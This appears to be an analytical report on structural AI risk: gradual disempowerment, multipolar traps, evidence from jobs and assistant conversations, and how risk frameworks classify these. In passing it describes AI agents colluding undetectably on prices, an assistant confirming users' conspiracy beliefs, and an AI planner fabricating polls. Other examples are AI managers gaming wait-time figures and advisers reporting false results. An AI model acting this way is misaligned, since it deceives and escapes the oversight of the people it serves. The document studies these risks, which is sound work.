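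Real competition also takes place under laws and professional norms. Scientists, whose poor statistical methods are one of Alexander's examples, have since worked together to raise their standards. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated market in which regulatory oversight reduced collusion between AI sellers. Alexander would accept this, since coordination is one of the four limits. But rules need enforcement, and governments can be in a trap too if relaxing the rules attracts business from abroad. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* reports that only strict enforcement curbed collusion in another experiment. Enforcement may also be hard because inspectors can't detect collusion just by reading the agents' written reasoning, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

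AI might make agreements easier to reach. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language model agents tended to cooperate over several rounds, although standard theory predicts that each would pursue its own interest. Software could also help parties commit to agreements. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of AI agents in social dilemmas, includes a mediator that acts for players who delegate their decisions to it, taking into account who else has delegated. For the ten firms, a mediator could keep review in place if all ten delegated and drop it at every firm that had delegated if any refused, which would give each firm good reason to delegate.

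But the same ability to agree lets sellers overcharge customers, so it matters who is party to the agreement. Measures that prevent harmful agreements may also hinder useful ones. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, more sellers and unequal access to data lowered prices because they made unspoken cooperation harder. If the same holds for safety, the conditions that keep prices low would also make it harder for sellers to maintain human review without a law or a binding contract.

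## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of dependence on people

Each of the ten firms that dropped human review also stopped needing its reviewers, who could no longer threaten to quit or refuse to approve a bad decision. In their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this kind of leverage across a whole society and never get it back. Their argument has five premises:

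1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people control them explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human participation: they need people to work, spend, pay taxes and consent.
2. AI can increasingly replace that participation, including in decision-making, art and companionship.
3. Competition rewards organizations that replace people, and those that refuse eventually lose out to those that don't.
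4. When people lose influence over one system, it becomes harder to keep their influence over the others.
5. The loss may become effectively irreversible, which would leave humanity permanently disempowered.

None of these steps requires an AI system that seeks power, and obedient systems could make matters worse. A human debt collector sometimes excuses a sick person from paying, but an AI system scored on how much money it recovers may not. A lender that replaces its staff with such systems can therefore become harsher without changing its goals.

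### What people supply to the economy, culture and the state

| System | What people supply now | What could replace it | Leverage people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, management, spending | AI workers and managers, trade between automated companies | Strikes, resignations, boycotts |
| Culture | Stories, news, arguments, company | AI-made works, AI curation, AI companions | Deciding which ideas spread |
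| State | Taxes, administration, military service, consent | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices and weapons | Withholding taxes, disobeying orders, revolt |

Supermarket staff can put pressure on the owners by striking, because empty shelves lose the owners money, but the staff lose that power if machines fill the shelves. Customers can still shop elsewhere, but most people get their money from wages, so those who lose their jobs also lose much of their power as customers. A company whose customers have no money might close, or it might switch to supplying other automated companies, as in Critch's production web.

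The less familiar part of the argument is about culture. Until now, beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children have tended to disappear along with those followers. If machines do the work and also write and spread the ideas, harmful beliefs no longer face that check. The researcher Tom Davidson criticizes most of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he thinks this is a great point.

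Elections are the most visible way people control a state, but a government also needs money, officials who carry out its orders and soldiers who obey them. If AI generates the money and does the work of officials and soldiers, people may keep the vote but lose much of their power to stop the government from ignoring it. Politicians might still sign laws that AI systems propose, draft and carry out.

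These losses can reinforce each other. If people try to protect their jobs through legislation, the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If that wins them weaker rules, they can replace more people and have more to spend next time.

### A misaligned economy without a misaligned machine

Kulveit and colleagues use headings such as "Misaligned Economy" and "Misaligned States". An economy has no principal, and nobody trained it, so they use "misaligned" in its broad sense and judge an economy by how well its results suit people.

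Suppose every bank uses an intent-aligned AI system that lends exactly as the bank's shareholders wish. If the banks then stop lending to anyone who lives on a wage, because wages have become unreliable, the economy serves most people worse and is more misaligned in the paper's sense. Correcting one bank's system would change little, so this harm would meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. Someone who sorted scenarios by the word "misaligned" would instead classify it as misalignment.

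The broad sense also makes alignment a matter of degree, and the degree depends on whose interests count. For example, an economy can serve its shareholders better every year while serving its tenants worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human civilization or human control of it, accepts that any assessment of human influence involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

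### How far the comparison with oil states holds

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits with a rentier state, which is funded by oil or another resource. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to educate its people and keep them healthy. A government with oil money can do without much of their work, keep taxes low, and reward its supporters.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries. They assembled data going back to 1800, controlled for these differences and found no systematic "resource curse".

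*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. It counted a country as an oil producer if it produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year. From 1940 to 1980, producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often if the threshold for a producer is $500. Andersen and Ross think this happened because governments began to receive more of the oil money. Before the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in non-Western countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or negotiated better terms.

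The political effect of AI profits may depend on whether governments can tax them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this for Britain. In the model, ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because most AI profits either leave the country as licence fees, which companies deduct before tax, or are competed away. Britain would then resemble an oil-producing country before the 1970s, with little revenue from its most valuable industry. A levy on AI revenue would capture the money and let the government support people who have no wages, but it would also make the government less dependent on people having jobs.

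Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

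Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports part of the paper's argument, since it suggests that rulers respond to leverage. It also means that people can keep some leverage after the state stops needing their taxes. Oil states offer little guidance on whether people could keep it against a government with automated surveillance and weapons, because these states still need human soldiers and officials.

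The oil evidence is less worrying for established democracies. Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies become democratic, not whether democracies fail. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains a democracy, though it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found any. AI also differs from oil as a source of revenue. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI may keep improving. But an oil field keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, while an AI company has to stay ahead of its competitors, so its profits may be a less reliable income for a state.

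### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues' first premise is that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because they needed human participation. Retired people are an obvious difficulty for this claim. They do little paid work and few could fight in a war, but rich democracies protect their pensions, largely because they vote. This suggests that explicit control, such as voting, can do much to protect people who lack economic leverage. It isn't a clean test, though, because working people pay for most of those pensions and expect to draw one themselves. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody works.

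Some critics object that people never had very firm control in the first place. A majority of voters can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre today, and wealth already buys influence. But people can still lose the partial influence they have. Voters who can't close a data centre this year can elect a government that regulates it, and that option is worth keeping. The objection is stronger against claims that disempowerment has already begun, because those claims require evidence that people have less influence than before, not just that they have little.

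### Will replacement be slow?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors, for instance, gained little until they redesigned their buildings and production lines.

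Slow adoption alone doesn't contradict a paper about *gradual* disempowerment, although it gives people more time to respond. The main disagreement is over where the process ends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, so people would keep control by changing jobs. In an early sign of this shift, MIT researchers who looked at more than 20 companies saw staff taking on supervisory work, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

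Supervisors with the same job title can have very different amounts of leverage. A loan officer has plenty if they understand an AI system's decisions and can overrule them, but very little if they approve three hundred decisions an hour because checking them properly would lose the bank business. The officer who approves that quickly may also be the next to lose their job. It would help to know how often supervisors overrule the systems and what happens to them when they do.

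### Would people still own everything?

Davidson's main objection is that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner can let AI systems run a business without any oversight and still collect the profits.

Suppose an economy yields 100 units of income, 60 in wages and 40 in returns on capital (all figures here are invented). The richest tenth earn 30% of the wages and own 70% of the capital, so they receive 46 units and everyone else receives 54. If AI takes over all the work and ownership stays the same, the richest tenth receive 70 and everyone else 30. Humans still receive everything, as Davidson says, but most of them have much less say over what the economy produces. If the economy also grew tenfold,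 everyone else would receive 300 units, so they would be far richer than before but still have a smaller share of the influence.

Davidson accepts that this points to a severe concentration of power, which he considers an important risk that can arise without anyone plotting to seize power. But he doesn't think it is the disempowerment of *all* humans that the paper predicts. Myerson's *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions.

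Defenders of the paper reply that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights exist because a state enforces them, and people who lose their savings can't fall back on wages if nobody will hire them. Owners may also keep their legal rights but lose control in practice. British monarchs once decided how to spend the taxes collected in their name. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how it is spent. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, imagines a corporate board that keeps all its legal powers but sees the share price collapse when it tries to overrule its AI's strategy.

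One reader objected to the royal example because kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs gave up most of what remained. On that reading, the monarchy's decline resembles an AI takeover by force more than a gradual one. Defenders of the example need only the later period, in which a legal owner keeps the title while someone else makes the decisions, but the history suggests that people with formal power fight to keep it.

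### Wouldn't somebody warn the people in charge?

Davidson also doubts that competition would force leaders to give up control. A few governments and companies dominate AI, and their leaders have strong reasons to keep control. If they have solved alignment, they can ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where their policies would lead. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

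The replies mostly concern what leaders do with good advice. Many leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Some might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Rivals who agree that they should cooperate can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

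Defenders also ask whom the AI advisers would serve. A government's AI systems might be loyal to the institution rather than to any minister, as a good civil servant is. A citizen's adviser may be much weaker than the thousands of systems the government runs, and it may refuse to help the citizen force a reform if that means breaking the law. Davidson responds by asking why officials wouldn't notice such systems taking over and change the systems' goals, or why a system loyal to the state wouldn't protect the state's people, as the state is formally supposed to do.

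Part of this disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Defenders say the argument works even if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. They accept that it fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Even under the weaker definition, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

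Davidson thinks the argument is most distinctive in an intermediate case, where AI systems don't seek power but don't quite represent people's interests either. He says only that this case may be plausible. Trying to make the best case for the paper, he imagines about twenty leading AI companies competing, while hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models for particular customers. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI build fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Others adopt beliefs that excuse their behavior, for example that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own aims.

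Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts such halfway alignment would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime, and they would probably either improve it until the danger passed or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work. He therefore sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of looking at misalignment and the concentration of power, not as a separate risk.

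### Would the damage spread, or would people fight back?

If the economy, culture and state reinforce each other, and all three now serve people fairly well, they might keep each other that way just as easily as they might spread a loss of human influence from one to another. Davidson says he couldn't tell from the paper why the loss would spread instead.

The paper's argument requires losses of human influence to spill over between systems faster than people repair them, so showing that spillovers exist isn't enough. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over both the economy and the state. Each year, elections, boycotts and lawsuits restore 30% of the loss in each system, but the loss in each also grows by 20% of the loss in the other. After a year the loss in each is 7 + 2 = 9 points, and it continues to shrink. If the spillover is 40% instead, the loss after a year is 7 + 4 = 11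 points, and it continues to grow. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios neglect how societies correct problems. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict too, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect a technology to do.

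Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organize. That is a reason to expect weaker resistance, but they don't estimate how much weaker. Some people are noticing. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented the argument to a general audience. Jedlička's criticism suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but the outcome still isn't safe, because conflict can also end in a harsher state or a rush to automate the army.

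### When is the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes having little influence from being permanently disempowered. It uses a hypothetical scale of human agency from 0 to 1, on which a low score means only that people have little influence at the time of the assessment. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have lost every realistic means of raising the score, and dependence on AI doesn't by itself imply this. A country whose hospitals can't run without AI isn't permanently disempowered if it can still change suppliers, train doctors and rewrite the rules.

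Davidson argues that a slow process leaves time to study the problem as it appears, with better AI to help, so there is less reason to work on it now than on sudden takeovers or coups. This holds only if people can still correct the problem by the time it becomes obvious. Strikes and soldiers' refusals to shoot protesters work only while employers and armies need people. A society could lose these checks over twenty comfortable years in which it had no reason to use them. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measures for this period, such as tracking human influence and requiring human oversight.

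### Evidence from jobs

If the second premise is right, employers will come to need people less. Two large studies from 2025 reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after chatbots became widespread in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

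For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

The studies don't necessarily conflict. Danish employers who keep their existing staff could still be hiring fewer beginners, and the American data extend later. Neither study randomly assigned AI to firms, so something else could have reduced hiring in fields such as software. Both predate the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

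The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people as pay, would be a more direct measure of the economy's dependence on workers. But it was falling in many countries before chatbots existed, and economists dispute the reasons, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. None of these figures measures workers' influence, which also depends on how easily they can be replaced and whether they can stop production. Dockworkers, for example, may still be able to stop production even as their numbers shrink.

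### Evidence from conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also looked for disempowerment in how people use AI assistants, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

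The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe.

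About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind was much more common in conversations on relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those on software development (less than 1%). The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, they found signs of a user adopting or acting on a distorted belief. In about one in 5,600, they found signs of a user doing something their own values didn't support, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

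These rates are low, but the activity is common. The researchers estimate that at a hundred million conversations a day, 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorting reality. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Rating errors, however, could make the count of severe cases too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows errors that matter when the behaviour is so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the conversations rated severe.

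In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one possible reason is that the kind of person who submits ratings changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who trained on such ratings could make the problem worse. This is a known risk of using user approval as a proxy.

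The study is only loosely connected to gradual disempowerment, although both use the word "disempowerment". By the study's definition, someone who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values is empowered, even if no employer or politician has reason to listen to them, while someone with false beliefs can count as disempowered despite having a vote, a job and a good deal of money. The findings bear mostly on explicit control, because people who vote or shop based on false beliefs can't steer institutions well. They provide almost no evidence about whether institutions still need people. Sharma and colleagues describe the gradual disempowerment scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

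A measure of influence over institutions would come closer. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes one for culture, a weighted average of four scores: how much of the widely consumed work people create, how much of its selection and distribution they control, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture. But an average can hide the loss of one crucial kind of influence. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.1 on control of selection and distribution and 0.9 on the other three would get 0.7 overall, even though machines chose nearly everything its people saw.

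## Measurement gaps and lost dependence on people compared

Measurement gaps and lost dependence on human participation are easy to confuse because both can leave people with bad hospitals. A country has a measurement gap if it runs its hospitals on misleading figures, which could happen even while its people still write its stories and choose its news. A country that no longer depends on human participation could publish accurate hospital figures, but nobody in power would have any reason to improve the hospitals.

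We can separate measurement gaps from lost dependence on people by comparing four hypothetical economies in which AI systems manage the hospitals. The economies differ only in whether the hospitals' measures are good and whether anyone in power needs ordinary people's work, spending and taxes.

### Four imagined economies

In the baseline economy, the AI managers aim for short waits and healthy patients, and independent inspectors check both. Nurses do much of the care, and taxes on wages pay for it. Owners, ministers, staff and patients all have some influence. If a scheduling change leaves cancer patients waiting, they complain, the inspectors confirm the delay, and the hospital reverses the change within weeks. The measures need only routine updates as medicine changes.

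In the mismeasured economy, hospitals count a wait only from when a patient joins the official list, and the AI managers have learned to delay adding patients, so ministers see waits falling. Nurses probably notice this first, because they work where patients arrive. The same people have influence as in the baseline economy, so nurses can strike, patients can take their money elsewhere, and voters can remove the minister. They don't have to understand the AI manager, as long as they can respond to its bad results by putting pressure on someone who can change it. Most of the damage is reversible, though not for patients who died waiting. The fix is to count waits from an earlier point and audit the records.

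That correction isn't guaranteed. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but being needed doesn't put people in control. His own example of people with almost no say is North Korea, whose rulers presumably still need farmers and soldiers. For the correction to happen, people also have to be able to organize, vote or quit.

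In the unstaffed economy, hospitals record every wait from the first phone call, and every AI manager does exactly what the hospital's owners ask. Machines do the nursing, and nearly all taxes come from AI companies. The owners close the hospitals in poorer towns because those hospitals earn too little. Anyone can look up how much longer people in those towns now wait, but there are no nurses to strike, and the patients have little money to spend elsewhere.

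Owners and officials have most of the influence in this economy. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI that replaces labour will make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organizations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. Only the second reason remains in the unstaffed economy. The closures are reversible while elections still matter, but elections may not always matter. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state, followed by something faster, such as a coup.

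To get the hospitals reopened, people would need power that doesn't depend on their being useful, such as a legal right to block closures or a share in the AI companies that nobody can take away. Neither better measures nor more obedient AI would reopen them. These protections would be easier to establish early. *Position* likewise argues that governments should pass its proposed tax on AI use before they lose all incentive to do so.

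The fourth economy combines faulty measurement with the loss of human staff. Its hospitals start timing waits late, and no nurses see the people waiting outside. Published waits fall every year. Residents of a town without a hospital know that something is wrong there, but the figures lead them to believe the rest of the country is doing well. Even the owners may be mistaken about what their hospitals do, which means that much of the actual influence has passed to the AI systems. This damage is the hardest to reverse, because people need accurate figures to know what to demand, and they need leverage to get those figures. Repair would probably have to start with someone who still has leverage, such as an owner whose family uses the hospitals.

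### How each problem worsens the other

To see how the two problems combine, suppose each economy starts with 20 harmful decisions in force, such as the closure of a ward that was saving lives, and adds 12 more each year. People can undo a decision only if they notice the harm and can force someone to act.

| Economy | Noticed each year | Undone once noticed | In force after one year | In force in the long run |
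|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 75% | 20 | 20 |
| Mismeasured | 20% | 75% | 29 | 80 |
| Unstaffed | 80% | 15% | 30 | 100 |
| Mismeasured and unstaffed | 20% | 15% | 31 | 400 |

Bad measures alone multiply the long-run harm by four, lost dependence alone by five, and both together by twenty. In the economy with both problems, repairing only the measures would leave 100 harmful decisions in force, and restoring only people's leverage would leave 80. After one year, though, the three damaged economies look almost the same, so you couldn't tell from a count of harmful decisions then which problem an economy had.

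Duvenaud calls truthful AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. They would help people notice harm, but they may do less to help people undo it. Duvenaud points out that everyone can see companies growing more bureaucratic, yet it keeps happening. In the last economy, even if perfect advice let people notice every harmful decision, 80 would remain in force unless the advice also gave people more leverage.

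Noticing and undoing affect each other in practice, although the table treats them separately. People who can't change anything may stop checking the figures, and people who see good figures have little reason to defend influence they don't seem to need. Kulveit and colleagues expect this in what they call relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and real growth masks their loss of influence. In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the appearance of prosperity is harder to trust because AI systems are optimizing it.

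A measure that used to work can also fail when the economy depends less on people. Profit is a rough guide to what customers value because customers can refuse to pay. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP, so a company usually has to please people to make a profit, or supply another company that does. If most spending came from automated companies, profit would mostly reflect what those companies wanted. Accountants would calculate profit as before, and nobody would have gamed it, but it would no longer track what most people value.

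In an intermediate case, employers still need people, but those people no longer help keep the work in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but the teams still get more done, the teams will outcompete those workers. Important work could then drift away from human values even while people still do part of it.

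### Wealth on paper and control over resources

*What failure looks like* contrasts increasing "my wealth on paper" with increasing "my effective control over resources". In the post's police example, the hard-to-measure goal is an outcome, less crime. In the wealth example, the goal is control itself, so if wealth on paper rises while control falls, people have lost influence.

Suppose an AI system manages a retired teacher's savings and reports that they have grown from $1 million to $10 million. If the report is false, an honest audit would reveal that, and the teacher could hire another manager and perhaps recover some of the money.

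The report could also be true. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If these now cost twenty times as much, the teacher can buy half as much of them as before. A better measure would show this loss but wouldn't lower the prices.

The money could also be real and prices steady, but the teacher's instructions could have no effect. On AXRP, Christiano described a very rich person who asks for things to happen, finds that nothing does, and can't work out whom to hold accountable. Accurate figures restore the owner's control only if false figures were what kept the owner from acting.

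### Three hard cases

An investor might pay to clean up a river and receive pictures of clear water from AI advisers while the river stays dirty. The result would be wrong, and the investor would also have lost control over it. The advisers might instead clean the river, but only because it suited them, and they would have sent the same pictures had it stayed dirty. The result would then be right, but the investor still would not have controlled it.

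Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish situational disempowerment from a failure of the world to match someone's values. They also say that deferring to an AI system isn't necessarily a problem. An investor who leaves every decision to an honest adviser, but could dismiss that adviser tomorrow, is still in control. The river case is therefore mainly a measurement gap, because an honest report would let the investor fix the problem. That changes if the advisers have also taken over the means of replacing them. Christiano gives this as one reason people may be unable to take back work they have delegated to AI.

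A government funded by taxes on AI companies is different, because it need not produce any wrong outcome. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes the make-up of state revenue as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway's oil share is close to Congo's mining share, but Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person, while the World Bank estimates that nearly three in four people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue is therefore better evidence of whether people have lost a safeguard than of whether they have lost control.

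A basic income paid from AI taxes would improve the outcome but could weaken people's position. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would gain economic leverage over citizens who once had leverage over it. Duvenaud imagines people becoming full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. That would make politics less stable and give governments a reason to exclude citizens from it.

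The think tank ITIF (2026) calculates that American tax revenue is fairly safe. Labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to push revenue below the previous year's level, and growth would restore revenue a year later. This suggests that the state can pay its bills, but not that it will still need workers' taxes to do so. Korinek and Lockwood expect the main burden of taxation to have to shift away from labour (*The future of tax policy*, 2026), and add that taxes on human consumption may also become inadequate once AI systems absorb a growing share of resources (*Public Finance in the Age of AI*). If they are right, governments may have to rely less on ordinary people's taxes just to keep hospitals funded. The danger here is the loss of control itself, which better hospital statistics wouldn't reduce.

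The hardest case is a population that is content with outcomes it can't change. Suppose everyone has a good home and good medical care, but no vote or protest could alter how the AI systems run things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss of potential even if life got no worse, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose. One could reply that most people today can't change most of what affects them, and that good medical care is worth more than a vote that rarely decides anything. But people couldn't make the AI systems keep providing that care, and they couldn't get a different life if they later wanted one.

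Contentment is also poor evidence that the outcome is good. Christiano told AXRP that a society on a bad path is "by construction now happy" with where it is, and that nobody outside it can point out the mistake. A satisfaction survey would give the same result whether people had chosen this life after careful thought or had learned to want what they got.

This case involves a wrong outcome only if people value control for its own sake. If they do, any measure of welfare that omits control is an incomplete proxy, like the care home's records. One could then argue that every case of lost dependence is a measurement gap, and that AI systems optimizing a complete measure would protect people's influence. This holds only if somebody makes the systems optimize that measure. In the unstaffed economy, the owners decide what the systems optimize, and they have little reason to choose a measure that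 would limit their own power.

### Signs that would tell the two apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence over the economy with measures such as AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. High values would suggest lost dependence on people, but wouldn't show whether a country's other figures were accurate.

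The five signs below might help distinguish the two mechanisms. The one about state revenue comes from *The Intelligence Curse*. The other four are original to this report and untested.

| Sign | Measurement gap | Lost dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recheck a random sample of cases | Their results are much worse than the official figures | Their results match the official figures |
| Owners and ministers learn of the harm | They are surprised, and some have suffered from it too | They already knew, and few have suffered from it |
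| Everyone learns of the harm | Someone soon fixes it | It continues |
| Workers strike for a week | The employer loses about as much as it would have ten years ago | The employer loses almost nothing |
| The state publishes its sources of revenue | Most comes from people's wages and spending | Most comes from AI companies |

In an economy with both problems, the inspectors would find a large gap, and the harm would continue after they published their findings. The recheck has to come first, because nobody would have a reason to look for harm based on the official figures.

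A harm that continues after exposure could also come from a multipolar trap. One way to check for this is to offer the companies a rule that binds them all. The ten firms that dropped human review would accept it, but the hospital owners in the unstaffed economy would refuse because the closures suit them.

Labour's share of income is easier to find than any of these signs, but harder to interpret. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share in American nonfarm business fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share was lower still in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. However, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) places the record low before the AI boom and cites the economist Gregory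 Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

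## Where current risk frameworks place these scenarios

Most published AI risk frameworks have no separate category for a measurement gap or for lost dependence on people. They sort risks by criteria such as the available remedy, the cause, the number of actors at fault, or whether anyone intended the harm, so they classify a proxy-optimizing AI economy differently depending on the criterion.

Three cases show how the frameworks differ: Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment. Few frameworks discuss all three by name, so many of the placements below are inferences from the frameworks' definitions.

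### Google DeepMind's four areas

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues is a plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It groups risks so that those in the same area call for similar safeguards, and arrives at four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has an AI system do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
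- **Mistakes:** a short sequence of the system's outputs causes harm that the system didn't know about. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one person or system would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" is much broader here than in ordinary speech. A system counts as knowing about a harm if it could in principle predict the factor that led to its harmful output, which means the factor lies in the system or its training. The system doesn't have to be able to explain the factor or to hide anything. Suppose training rewards an AI stock trader for profits and punishes it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. The trader may come to believe "honestly" that its trades are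 legitimate, but it would still be misaligned. If an AI assistant jokes about death to someone it doesn't know is at a funeral, however, it has only made a mistake, because the reason the joke hurts lies outside the system.

By this definition, the police system in Part I is misaligned if its developers wanted fewer burglaries. The system could predict that a longer form would reduce reports without reducing burglaries. The paper lists two possible sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and this case would be an example of the first.

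One of the paper's examples of misalignment closely resembles Part I. An AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It persuades the planners to agree, fabricates polls showing public support and hides complaints, because it believes residents would approve if they knew better. Unlike Part I, the example involves only one AI system and has no competing supplier or worried mayor.

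The definition also depends on what the developer intended, so a harmful system can fit none of the four areas. Suppose a mayor orders a system that will lower the crime figures by any means, and the supplier builds it. The system harms residents, but it isn't misaligned, because it does what its developer intended. The mayor isn't misusing it either, because misuse must also go against the developer's wishes. And the harm isn't structural if a more honest mayor would have ordered an honest system, because changing one person's behaviour would then have prevented it.

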